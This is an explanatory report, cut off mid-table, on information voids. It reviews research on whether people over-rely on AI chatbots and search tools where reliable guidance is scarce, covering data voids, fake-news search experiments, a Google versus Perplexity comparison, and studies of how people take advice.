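# Information voids and over-reliance on AI answers where expert guidance is scarce

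## What an information void is and what counts as over-reliance

An information void is a question on which little or no reliable guidance exists, or none that the person asking can reach. Researchers who study search engines call such questions data voids. Many people now put them to chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that write answers in prose. One worry is that people rely on chatbots most where their answers are weakest. This is a hypothesis, and testing it requires defining its terms carefully.

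Suppose a parent asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for a child. Ulvexa is a fictional example from *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026). Suppose also that the only two web pages about it are a sales page and a blog post by the same seller. A search engine puts those two first and fills the rest of the list with the closest matches, perhaps a product with a similar spelling and a general page on children's vitamins. The parent may still believe the sales page, but the list looks odd because it includes no hospital, regulator or newspaper, and the only two results about Ulvexa come from someone selling it. A web-searching chatbot, which runs searches, reads some of the pages and writes a single answer from them, can turn the same two pages into a tidy paragraph on ingredients, dose and safety, with a couple of links at the end. It may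 or may not add that it found nothing else.

### Data voids in search engines

The term "data void" comes from Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing. With danah boyd, a researcher at Microsoft and founder of the institute Data & Society, he applied it to search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) illustrates an ordinary void with a search for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. Google and Bing each reported tens of thousands of results, but the front page consisted mostly of pages that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town in the country. Bing received only a few searches for the name in February 2018, probably from Golebiewski and boyd themselves. With so little competition, anyone could have got a new page onto the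 front page with modest effort. The front page matters most because fewer than 3% of Bing searches went beyond it.

Most voids do no harm. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) describes a 2004 contest among search consultants to top Google's results for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had never appeared on the web. A blogger won with a single post that still ranked first fifteen years later. Voids become a problem when something leads many people to search for a term with little or no content behind it, and the 2019 edition of Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* lists five ways this happens.

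Breaking news creates the most sudden information voids. Almost nobody had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, far-right posters had spread the false claim that the killer belonged to Antifa, a left-wing movement. Newsweek exposed the campaign, but search pages cut off its headline after the words "Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders", so it appeared to repeat the claim. Reliable reporting soon fills such voids, but too late for people who searched early.

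With strategic new terms, manipulators write pages about a phrase before they spread it. After the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, conspiracy forums began to call the survivors and parents "crisis actors". Years later, a television interviewer raised the phrase with a survivor of another school shooting, and viewers who looked it up found a large stock of conspiracy videos, as boyd recounted in *The Fragmentation of Truth* (2019).

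Outdated terms are ones that writers stop using before searchers do. Guerra and colleagues repeat the example of "social justice", where newer pages by opponents mocking "social justice warriors" replaced pages by activists and institutions. Fragmented concepts arise when two phrasings of one subject lead to separate sets of pages. In the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned different accounts of the same scandal. Problematic queries are questions that few reputable writers think to answer in the form people ask them. When boyd spoke in early 2019, the top YouTube result for "Did the Holocaust happen?" was a video by a Holocaust denier.

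In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalled that search engines of that period gave users no indication when there was too little information, because their designers had built them to always return something.

### Coverage, evidence and access gaps

All five types concern search terms. That is too narrow for chatbots, since many people turn to them for reasons unrelated to a lack of web content. This report therefore groups the cases that follow by why a person finds no good answer. The grouping is a working one and does not come from any of the works cited.

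In a coverage gap, reliable writers have published little on the web, so whatever anyone has published dominates. People may still know the truth offline, as the residents of Harrold-Oklaunion know their own town. In an evidence gap, nobody can give a firm answer because no one has done the research or the experts disagree, and publishing more web pages will not close the gap. In an access gap, good guidance exists, but a particular person cannot reach, afford, find or read it. Examples include a patient with a nine-month wait for a specialist and a voter whose county prints its instructions in a language the voter does not read.

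boyd's 2024 essay has a rival list, most of it borrowed from scholars who study ignorance: what nobody yet knows, what people have forgotten or lost, what someone has deliberately polluted, and what nobody has put online in a form that machines can read. Some of this maps onto the gaps above. What nobody yet knows is an evidence gap, and what nobody has put online is a coverage gap. The list has no place for the patient on the waiting list, however, because it describes the state of knowledge and not the position of the person asking.

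The gaps can overlap. If Ulvexa were real, it would fall into both a coverage gap and an evidence gap, since no one independent has written about it and no one has tested it. The type of gap still affects what to expect of a chatbot. In an access gap, the model may well have learned the guidance that the person cannot reach, and can give a good answer. In a coverage gap, it has little to work from. In an evidence gap, the correct answer is that nobody knows, and a confident answer is a mistake even if later research supports it.

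### Two routes to an answer

A chatbot can answer from what its model learned in training or from pages it finds by searching the web. In training, the model processed enormous amounts of text and learned the facts that were repeated often, but it tends to guess at facts that were rarely repeated. Some products always search, and others leave the choice to the model.

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with those of five AI search tools on 4,706 queries in September 2025. In a side test, the researchers asked the tools for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could choose whether to search, ran no searches and got every capital right. It also didn't search when the researchers entered "ricky hatton cause of death", and it reported that Hatton, a boxer who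 had just died, was alive.

Which route matters more depends on how familiar the subject is. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this by altering GPT-4o's search results. The model was given a set of web excerpts and ranked, for example, the best family cars or the best family-law firms in Toronto. The researchers then swapped the names of two candidates throughout the excerpts, had the model rank the candidates again, and counted how many places they moved on average. Candidates moved 2.60 places for well-known products and 4.63 for niche subjects. When the researchers only shuffled the order of the excerpts, candidates moved 2.30 places for familiar products and 4.15 for niche subjects. About 16% of the names in the rankings of familiar products appeared in none of the excerpts, so the model must have supplied them from training.

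A Toronto law firm is hardly an example of an information void, and rankings by one older model are limited evidence for a general rule. Still, it makes sense that the pages a model finds affect its answer more when it learned less about the subject in training. In a coverage gap, it may find only pages like the two about Ulvexa.

Most of them are also not pages that Google would have listed. Kirsten and colleagues studied AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its ordinary results, and found that 53% of the websites they drew on were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query and 27% were missing from its top hundred. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. Of all the links that either the AI Overview or the ordinary results gave for a query, on average only 18% appeared in both.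 The AI Overviews drew less often than the ordinary results on government and educational sites, but no more often on bad sites, such as those with security threats. ChatGPT's search feature cites even fewer sources, with a median of three per answer according to *Answer Bubbles* (2026).

None of this proves that the AI tools choose worse pages. Google and Bing have even less in common. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, Grossman and colleagues scored the two search engines' agreement at 0.14 on a sample of 100 queries, compared with 0.23 for Google's list and its AI Overviews. Across all their queries, Kirsten and colleagues found that the AI tools covered about as many of the relevant subtopics as Google's ten links did. But on garbled or ambiguous queries, where the engines agreed least, Google's list covered 67% of the subtopics, AI Overviews 55%, and GPT-4o with optional search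 48%.

The form of the answer matters more for voids. A reader can see when ten search results contradict one another, but someone who asks an AI tool once sees neither that disagreement nor whether the tool would give the same answer again. Kirsten and colleagues put together questions that allow only a yes, a no or something in between, and labelled each of Google's top ten results separately. All ten took the same position on just 16% of the questions, whereas the AI tools gave a plain yes or no 74% of the time. When the researchers asked again five minutes later, the verdict changed on 9% to 27% of questions, depending on the tool, even with randomness set to zero where the tool allowed it.

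Citations only partly make up for this. Hours before Jake Paul fought Anthony Joshua in December 2025, an AI Overview named Paul as the winner and cited several sources. Grossman and colleagues found that only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, had made the claim. A reader would have had to open the links to notice, and readers rarely do. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a measurement in which people clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary.

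Google may already be limiting AI answers where it can detect a risk. In the same study, AI Overviews appeared for about half of ordinary queries but only 8.1% of trending ones, which Grossman and colleagues suggest could be a deliberate guardrail. If so, it suits breaking news, where Google can detect an information void from a sudden rush of searches. There is no such rush when one parent asks about an obscure supplement.

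### Measuring over-reliance

Reliance here means acting on or believing an AI answer, whether it is right or wrong. It is something people do, not something they feel, a point on which Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, insist. A person can distrust a chatbot and follow it anyway for want of anything else. Over-reliance means accepting an AI answer that is wrong, or trusting it more than its accuracy warrants. As a number, it is the share of wrong AI answers that a person accepts:

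over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers received

Its opposite, under-reliance, is the share of right answers that the person rejects. For example, someone might ask the same chatbot 100 well-covered questions and 100 questions from a void, and in each set accept nine in ten of its right answers and half of its wrong ones.

| | Well-covered questions | Questions in a void |
|---|---|---|
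| AI answers right / wrong | 80 / 20 | 40 / 60 |
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 36 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 30 |
| Reliance (all answers accepted) | 82% | 66% |
| Over-reliance | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% | 30 ÷ 60 = 50% |
| Under-reliance | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% | 4 ÷ 40 = 10% |

In the void, this person relies on the chatbot less, over-relies at the same rate, and ends up with three times as many false beliefs. Voids can therefore cause harm even if, by one definition, they don't make people over-rely. If a study reports only one of these figures, readers can't infer the other two.

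The plain measure has the known flaw of counting wrong answers that people already believed before asking. If the person already believed 4 of the 10 wrong answers accepted in the left-hand column, the chatbot changed their mind only 6 times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. In 20 of them, people answered before seeing the AI's answer, and 10 used stricter scores that count only the cases where the two answers initially differed. The flaw probably matters less in an information void, because people often have no answer of their own to begin with.

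Over-reliance is harder to identify with chatbots. Most of the older experiments used systems that gave a single verdict, which a person could accept or reject. A chatbot writes paragraphs, and as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a reader may accept one claim, doubt the next, and drift toward the chatbot's framing over several turns without ever making a clear decision. In an evidence gap, there is also no established answer to check the chatbot against, so we can only use the other half of the definition, which is whether people come away more certain than the evidence allows.

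### When relying on a poor answer makes sense

A person can have a high over-reliance score without having been foolish. In the earlier example, the chatbot gets 40 of the 100 questions in the void right. If the person alone would get 25 right and has no way to tell the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, accepting everything gives 40 right answers and an over-reliance score of 100%, the worst possible, while rejecting everything gives 25 right answers and a perfect score of 0%.

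For reasons like this, Ibrahim and colleagues want researchers to look at outcomes, namely whether people who relied on the chatbot got what they needed and whether people who refused would have done better by relying on it. Checking also takes time and attention, which are limited. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that under-reliance is studied less than over-reliance and can do as much harm.

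The comparison also has to include doing nothing. If each right answer scores +1 and each wrong one −1, following the chatbot in the void scores −20 and following one's own guesses scores −50, so a person who must act today should follow the chatbot. A person who can wait scores 0, which is better than either. The parent in the Ulvexa example can wait, by not buying the supplement or by asking a pharmacist first, but someone with a form due tomorrow and no lawyer may not be able to.

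Few studies measure all of this at once. Experiments on what chatbots write, such as the one in which Guerra and colleagues planted their own pages for chatbots to find, have no users, so they cannot show that anyone was misled. Experiments on users often give them answers that the researchers wrote, so they don't test what chatbots write. Each case therefore raises three separate questions: whether people rely on AI answers more in the void than elsewhere, whether the answers there are worse, and whether another source that these people could have reached would have served them better.

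## Checking a false news story with Google and with an AI search tool

A false news story that is a day or two old is a good information void to use in an experiment. The only pages that use its key phrases may be the story itself and copies of it, because newspapers and fact-checking sites have not covered it yet. Professional fact-checkers can usually still tell that it is false, so researchers have a correct answer to score people against, which they would not have in an evidence gap. The story is also too recent to be in a chatbot's training data, so the chatbot's answer depends heavily on the pages it finds.

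Kevin Aslett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, and colleagues at New York University and Stanford used such stories to test the popular advice to look up anything that seems doubtful. The US Surgeon General's office recommended in 2021 that people type a health claim into a search engine to see whether a credible source had verified it, according to Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation*. In five experiments between late 2019 and 2022, Aslett's team found that searching made people more likely to believe false stories. They published the results in *Nature* at the end of 2023.

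### Five experiments on looking it up

*Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, describes how the researchers chose stories for an experiment of the same design. Each day they took the most popular article of the previous 24 hours from each of five groups of websites: liberal and conservative mainstream outlets, and low-quality outlets that leaned left, leaned right or had no clear leaning. Earlier experiments often used stories that were months old or already debunked, and by then a search may turn up the debunking. The researchers sent the articles to participants and to six professional fact-checkers, whose most common verdict counted as the truth. One group of participants read the articles and judged whether they were true. The researchers encouraged the other group to search online for evidence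 before judging.

The *Nature* experiments varied this design. The table gives their results for false or misleading stories, as reported in Nieman Lab's *Asking people to “do the research” on fake news stories* (2024).

| Study | Participants | Stories | Effect of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,006 | Under 48 hours old | People who searched were 19% more likely to rate the story true than people who did not |
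| 2 | 4,252 | Just published; people rated them before and after searching | 17.6% of those who were right at first switched to "true"; 5.8% of those who were wrong at first switched to "false or misleading" |
| 3 | 4,042 | Three to six months old; rated before and after | 18% more people rated the story true after searching |
| 4 | 1,130 | New stories about COVID-19, June 2020; rated before and after | 20% rise in the likelihood of believing the story |
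| 5 | 1,677 | As in Study 1, with a browser extension that recorded searches | A larger rise than in the other four |

The percentages do not all measure the same thing. The 19% in Study 1 is a relative increase. In the companion paper, Aslett and colleagues report an absolute increase of 5.9 percentage points in the chance that someone rated a false story true after being encouraged to search, or about one extra person in seventeen. That would be a 19% increase if about 31% of people believed the story without searching. The 17.6% in Study 2 is the share of people who changed their minds after getting the answer right.

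In the companion experiment, searching had no measurable effect on how many people correctly called a false story false. The net increase in people who believed it therefore came from those who would otherwise have said they could not tell.

Searching also raised the chance of rating a true story true by 7.1 percentage points, although in the *Nature* experiments the team found this consistently only for true stories from low-quality sites. Whether searching does more good than harm therefore depends on the mix of true and false stories people check. If both effects held for everyone, a person who checked 90 true stories and 10 false ones would gain about six correct beliefs and less than one false belief. A person who checked 50 of each would gain 3.6 correct beliefs and 3.0 false ones. People probably look up stories that seem odd, so the second mix may be closer to real life.

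Studies 3 and 4 suggest that a false story can remain in an information void even when it is no longer new. CSMaP's *Evaluating the Truthfulness of Fake News Through Online Searches*, the New York University centre's announcement of its work, concludes that the effect did not weaken over months. One likely reason is that fact-checkers never examine most false stories, so some of these voids never fill. Reporters can also cover a subject thoroughly without addressing a particular false claim about it. COVID-19 was one of the most heavily reported subjects in the world in June 2020, yet searching still made false stories about it more believable.

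### Are poor search results to blame?

In Study 5, the researchers looked for the cause by scoring the websites in people's search results with ratings from NewsGuard, a company that grades news sites from 0 to 100. Of the people who checked a false story, 38% got at least one low-quality site among their top results, compared with 15% of those who checked a true one.

The researchers then compared two groups of people who had searched with people who had not. In one group, at least a tenth of the links people received came from sites scoring below 60. In the other, the top ten results all came from sites scoring above 85. Searching increased belief in false stories only in the group that got low-scoring sites. The comparison left out the 58% of ratings for which the results fell between these two categories.

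This fits the data-void explanation but does not prove it, because nobody assigned the search results at random. People who got poor results had typed different words and had lower digital literacy on average, so they might have been easier to mislead whatever Google showed them.

The words they typed made a large difference. About 9% of all queries were just the article's headline or web address. Of those that used a false article's headline or address, 77% returned at least one unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. Part of that gap is expected, since a search for a headline should return the article itself. But according to Scientific American, misinformation other than the original article also appeared in more than half of these searches.

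One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of lockdowns and vaccine mandates. At least one unreliable site appeared in the results for 63% of queries that included "engineered famine", but for none of the queries that used "famine" without "engineered". The phrase had the same effect as the strategic new terms that Golebiewski and boyd describe, whether or not anyone planned it.

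*Query Smarter, Trust Better* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the search logs from Study 5 and found a similar pattern across 765 queries about misleading articles. People who came to believe the article had entered 354 of these queries, or 46%. They used more words from the headline than people who recognised the article as misleading, ran fewer searches (1.5 on average against 1.8), and got results with a lower average NewsGuard score (82.9 against 87.3). The difference in scores is small, and cause and effect could run the other way, since someone who already doubts a story may be more likely to search in neutral words and to keep searching.

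Political wishful thinking is a less likely explanation. In the companion paper, searching raised belief in false stories by 9 points among people whose politics matched the story and by 12 points among people whose politics did not, and the difference was not significant.

Telling people how to search better has not helped much so far. Elsweiler and colleagues asked 200 people to each check one recent misleading article, and showed most of them a tip beside the search results, such as to write queries in their own words. None of the four tips significantly improved the quality of the results people got. The most promising tip was to read all the results before writing a query. Of the people who saw it, 78% recognised the article as misleading, compared with 60% of those who saw no tip. This difference could easily be due to chance, because each group had only about 40 people and the researchers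 had not planned to test it.

In Scientific American, two outside researchers raised objections to the *Nature* study. Danaë Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania said that participants did not choose whether to search, and people who do choose might behave differently. Joel Breakstone of Stanford noted that the fact-checkers sometimes disagreed, and that searching increased belief more for the stories they disagreed on most. Some of the stories may therefore have been confusing rather than plainly false, which would make the problem partly an evidence gap.

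Searching doesn't always make people more likely to believe misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a smaller study from 2023, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched online. Their average rating of the videos' credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

### Google against Perplexity

The New York University group later ran a similar experiment comparing Google with Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web. Kylan Rutherford, a co-author of the resulting paper, "From Search Engines to Answer Engines", described the experiment in Siegel Family Endowment's interview *AI and the Search for Truth*. The researchers chose Perplexity because they needed a tool that could read that day's news, and the free version of ChatGPT could not search the web until partway through the experiment.

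The earlier result for Google held up. In data voids, Perplexity also seemed to increase belief in misinformation, but at a much lower rate than Google. Among people who used Perplexity effectively, there was almost no increase. Rutherford said that participants got the answer right more often with Perplexity than with Google.

If this is right, it is strong evidence against the simplest version of the worry about voids. AI answers may be worse in a void than elsewhere, but people there still do better with the AI tool than with the search engine they would probably have used instead. Not checking a false story at all is better still, since even Perplexity left people slightly more inclined to believe it, but readers don't know in advance that the story is false.

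Rutherford gave these results in words, without figures, so it is hard to say how large a difference "much lower" means. The finding about effective users has the same weakness as the split by search quality in Study 5. People who use a tool well may be more careful in general and might have been hard to fool with any tool, so the "almost nothing" result may reflect those users more than Perplexity.

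### The same comparison on well-covered subjects

Search engines and chatbots do about equally well on subjects with plenty of good information. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain, in a project led from the UK AI Security Institute. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four subjects, chosen at random, with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral), and rated all the statements again.

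Research with either tool increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones. In the statistical model, research widened the gap in belief between true and false statements by 0.26, and the chatbots' effect differed from the search engines' by 0.02. The 95% interval around that difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so the chatbots could have been about a third less effective than the search engines or about 50% more effective. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search engine users.

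In a second trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to argue for one side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to what people learned.

Search engines made people better informed about well-covered subjects but more likely to believe new false stories. This contrast is good evidence that information voids matter, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The British participants had not recently read a false article that gave them phrases to search for. Most of the chatbots in the British trials had no web search and answered from their training, which was enough for questions about climate change or immigration but would have been little use for checking a story from the day before.

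The British researchers also surveyed 2,499 people just after the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users had used one to look into politics or current affairs in the run-up to the vote, and 87% of those users considered it accurate. People rely on chatbots outside information voids too, but neither the British trials nor the interview with Rutherford shows whether they rely on them more inside a void.

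### Why the AI tool might do better

Evidence from other AI tools gives little support to the obvious explanation that Perplexity finds better pages than Google. Grossman and colleagues found that, for political queries, 10.6% of the sources in Google's ordinary results came from websites with questionable credibility ratings, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini, Google's chatbot. Only about half of the sources had a rating, and the comparison did not include Perplexity.

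Better search terms are a more promising explanation. A person who pastes a headline into Google searches for exactly those words, whereas a web-searching chatbot can write its own queries, which might find better sources. Elsweiler and colleagues had a small language model, Llama 3, read the 17 false articles from Study 5 and write searches to check them. Its queries shared few words with the headlines, and the sites they returned had an average NewsGuard score of about 95, well above the scores for human searchers. When the model read the full text of an article instead of just the headline and first paragraph, its queries used more of the article's wording and its first searches returned slightly worse results.

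However, the comparison overstates the model's advantage. The articles were more than two years old by then, and many had disappeared from the web. Elsweiler and colleagues think much of the improvement came from these removals and from search engines ranking poor pages lower. Later fact-checks cannot explain it, because the researchers discarded every result published after the original article.

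A chatbot also reads the pages before it answers, and it may detect that a claim is far-fetched or that only partisan sites repeat it. Hurried readers often skip this step. Rutherford said that quite a few participants used the search tool instead of reading the article. That probably made their judgments less accurate, since Aslett and colleagues found that people who saw an article's full text were 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to judge it correctly than people who saw only the headline and opening.

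Still, a model's judgement depends on having good sources. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave chatbots summaries of articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The best set-up scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.27 without the summaries, but in an information void there are no such summaries to retrieve.

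The form of the answer could also matter, because a chatbot can explain why a claim is wrong, while a list of links leaves the reader to work it out. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), a trial across three countries, found that talking to a chatbot improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by about a tenth of a standard deviation, while links alone produced no significant improvement. But the chatbot and the links reduced people's willingness to share false claims by the same amount, so any advantage of conversation is small.

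MIT Media Lab's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports a larger effect. In a four-week study, 67 people were 21% more accurate at spotting fake news while a chatbot was helping them. However, the researchers had designed the chatbot to guide people toward the right answer, and according to the full title of their paper, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the conversations "Build No Lasting Discernment Skills".

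A less favourable possibility is that an AI tool casts doubt on all recent news. That would protect people from false stories but also make them doubt true ones. An earlier version of ChatGPT had this problem when *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested it as a fact-checker. It correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, it labelled only 15% of true headlines as true and was unsure about most of the rest. Overall, its help did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. People were also more likely to believe a false headline when ChatGPT said it was unsure, which is a problem in an information void, where "unsure" is often the honest answer. Rutherford's remark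 that Perplexity users got more answers right suggests that doubt about all recent news is not the full explanation, but the interview does not separate true stories from false ones.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment tested one AI tool, and others may behave differently. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots did better than search engines, but AI-written search summaries did worse. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam also found problems with those summaries in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*. Google has often withheld them in information voids, which Rutherford considers ironic because he thinks AI could help most there. The tools have also changed a great deal since the experiment, when Perplexity was unusual in offering free web search with its answers. Most chatbots can now search the web.

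News is also an unusual kind of void. If a story is important, reliable outlets will pick it up within hours, and Rutherford advises readers to wait. An obscure supplement may never get any coverage. False news also tends to be implausible, so a model with good general knowledge has some reason to doubt a story even when every page it finds supports it. A wrong dose for a supplement or a wrong deadline for a local form looks as plausible as the right one. If the AI tool's advantage comes from noticing implausible claims, it could disappear for questions like these.

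Perplexity could mislead fewer people than Google overall and still be more convincing when it is wrong, and an average would not show this. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared AI search with ordinary search in two online experiments. People finished faster with the AI tool. Their decisions were as accurate as with ordinary search when the tool's information was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

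Many participants assigned to use Perplexity also checked Google, which blurred the comparison. Perplexity on its own would have done even better than the experiment suggests if Google's results pulled these people toward the false story, but worse if the second check made them more careful.

These participants did not trust the AI tool blindly, even in an information void. According to Rutherford, they were willing to proceed once Perplexity and Google gave the same answer. That is a sensible test for well-covered subjects, but in a void both tools may have found the same few pages, in which case their agreement adds almost no evidence.

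## Whether people take more AI advice as questions get harder

Psychologists studied advice from algorithms long before chatbots existed, and their experiments provide fairly good evidence that people take more of it as questions get harder, at least for numerical guesses. If that pattern holds, people may rely on AI most in an information void, where they have no idea of the answer. But hardly anyone has tested whether people treat a void like a very hard question.

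### Estimating crowds in photographs

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,500 people. Each participant estimated the size of the crowd in each of ten photographs, and the crowds ranged from 15 to 5,000 people. Half of the photographs were hard, and each easy one showed a quarter of a hard one, enlarged.

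Participants made an estimate, saw a suggested number, and then estimated again. The number was labeled as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the number was always the correct count, so any difference in results between the labels came from what people thought of the source.

The researchers measured reliance as weight on advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate toward the advice:

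weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates 400 people, reads that the algorithm counted 1,000, and changes the estimate to 550. The weight on advice is (550 − 400) ÷ (1,000 − 400) = 150 ÷ 600 = 0.25. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1.

People gave more weight to advice on hard photographs, whoever it came from. In the first experiment, the weight on other people's advice was 0.132 higher for hard photographs than for easy ones. Labelling the advice as an algorithm's added 0.108 to the weight on easy photographs and 0.036 more than that on hard ones. The extra amount on hard photographs was similar in the other two experiments, at 0.038 and 0.037. In the second experiment, where each person saw both labels, people preferred the algorithm's advice only on hard photographs,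 as its advantage on easy ones was not significant.

The pattern is consistent, but the effect specific to algorithms is small. In the example above, an extra weight of 0.036 would move the final estimate by about 22 people. In the first experiment, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.17 between easy and hard photographs, and the weight on human advice rose by roughly four-fifths as much. The experiments therefore mainly show that people take more advice of any kind when they find a question hard. That may be enough to increase reliance on AI in an information void, where a chatbot could be the only adviser available.

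Bogert and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, difficulty did not affect how much people preferred algorithms, and in another, people relied on algorithms less as the task got harder.

### Bad advice on hard questions

In the third experiment, half the suggestions were twice the true count. People gave this bad advice about 0.11 less weight than good advice when it came from other people, and over 0.14 less when it came from an algorithm. The larger drop for the algorithm is some evidence that people don't trust computers blindly.

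However, this seems to have protected people only on the easy photographs. On hard photographs, the gap between the weight people gave to good and bad advice shrank by 0.146, enough to eliminate it. These figures imply that people followed bad advice on hard photographs about as much as good advice, though Bogert and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. That makes sense, because few people can tell a crowd of 2,000 from one of 4,000, while almost anyone can tell a group of 20 from one of 40.

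For information voids, this matters more than the small preference for algorithms, because a person who knows nothing about a subject has no rough estimate to compare an answer with. The experiment may understate the problem, since every participant could at least see the crowd.

### Experienced forecasters and lay people

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 US national security professionals, who regularly made forecasts at work, with 301 lay people. Both groups estimated a man's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. They then saw advice from either an algorithm or other people and could revise their answers. The lay people gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice, while the professionals heavily discounted both. As a result, the lay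 people's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals' when the advice came from an algorithm.

People may take more advice when they know less about a subject. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, review other evidence for this pattern. In one study, experienced radiologists more often ignored correct AI advice, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that the main cause is how much expertise people feel they have, regardless of what they actually know. A parent asking about an obscure supplement probably feels like a novice, but someone who has spent weeks reading what its promoters write may not.

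This pattern may not extend to people who know nothing about the subject. The professionals in the forecasting experiment differed from the other group in more than expertise, since 67 of the 70 were men and they were seven years older on average. Logg and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 202 members of the public estimated a person's weight. How much advice people took was not related to their confidence in their first estimate or to how difficult they found the task, and those who were less comfortable with numbers took less of the algorithm's advice.

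Lay people did not accept all the advice either. In that experiment, their average weight on advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. In a later experiment, Logg and colleagues told people that an algorithm had based its estimate on the estimates of 314 other people. The best strategy was to adopt the algorithm's estimate completely, but the average weight was only 0.34. People more often relied too little than too much on this older kind of numerical advice.

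### Decisions with an AI search tool

People behave differently with chatbots, perhaps because they often ask before forming their own view. Researchers cannot calculate weight on advice for someone who has no first estimate. Those who study chatbots usually count how often people end up with the AI's answer.

In the first of the experiments Spatharioti and colleagues ran in 2023, 90 people chose between pairs of SUVs for an imaginary delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. One group used a search engine, and the other used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which answered in prose without citing sources. On the first four pairs, the AI group chose correctly 95% of the time and the search group 92%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group took about half as long.

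The fifth pair was a trap because it included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Accuracy was 93% in the search group but only 47% in the AI group. Of the 51 people who used the AI tool, 27 received a wrong answer, and all of them accepted it without asking again, an over-reliance rate of 100%. Most of those who got the right answer had reworded the question or asked several questions, so the tool had not misled them in the first place. Afterwards, the AI group rated the results as no less reliable than the search group did.

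Almost everyone with a search engine found the correct figures, so this was not an information void. The question was harder than the first four for the model but not for the participants, and nothing in the answer showed this. A handful of wrong answers about one car, from an old model, cannot establish a general rate of over-reliance. But they do show that people can over-rely completely even on a subject with plenty of good information. In that case, a void could not make the rate any worse, but it would change the search group's result because there would be no correct figures to find.

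Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested a tool that extracts data from documents and found preliminary signs that people relied on it inappropriately more often when the answer was complex. Here too, a correct answer existed and could be found in the documents.

In a second experiment, with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted the model's lower-confidence numbers in red. This raised accuracy on the trap question from 26% to 53%, and to 58% when the tool also marked higher-confidence numbers in green. The highlighting worked mostly by prompting people to ask again. Asking again was reliable here because the researchers had supplied the tool with the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the trap pair. In an information void, a second query may produce the same mistake or a new one.

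### Do search results help people catch errors?

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice hallucinations when they can compare AI answers with search results. They showed 560 people nine questions each, with answers written by language models. Three of the answers were accurate, three contained a subtle hallucination, and three contained an obvious one. Some participants saw only the answers, some also saw Google's top three results, and some had to run a search themselves. Everyone rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5.

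| Type of answer | No search results | Top three results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
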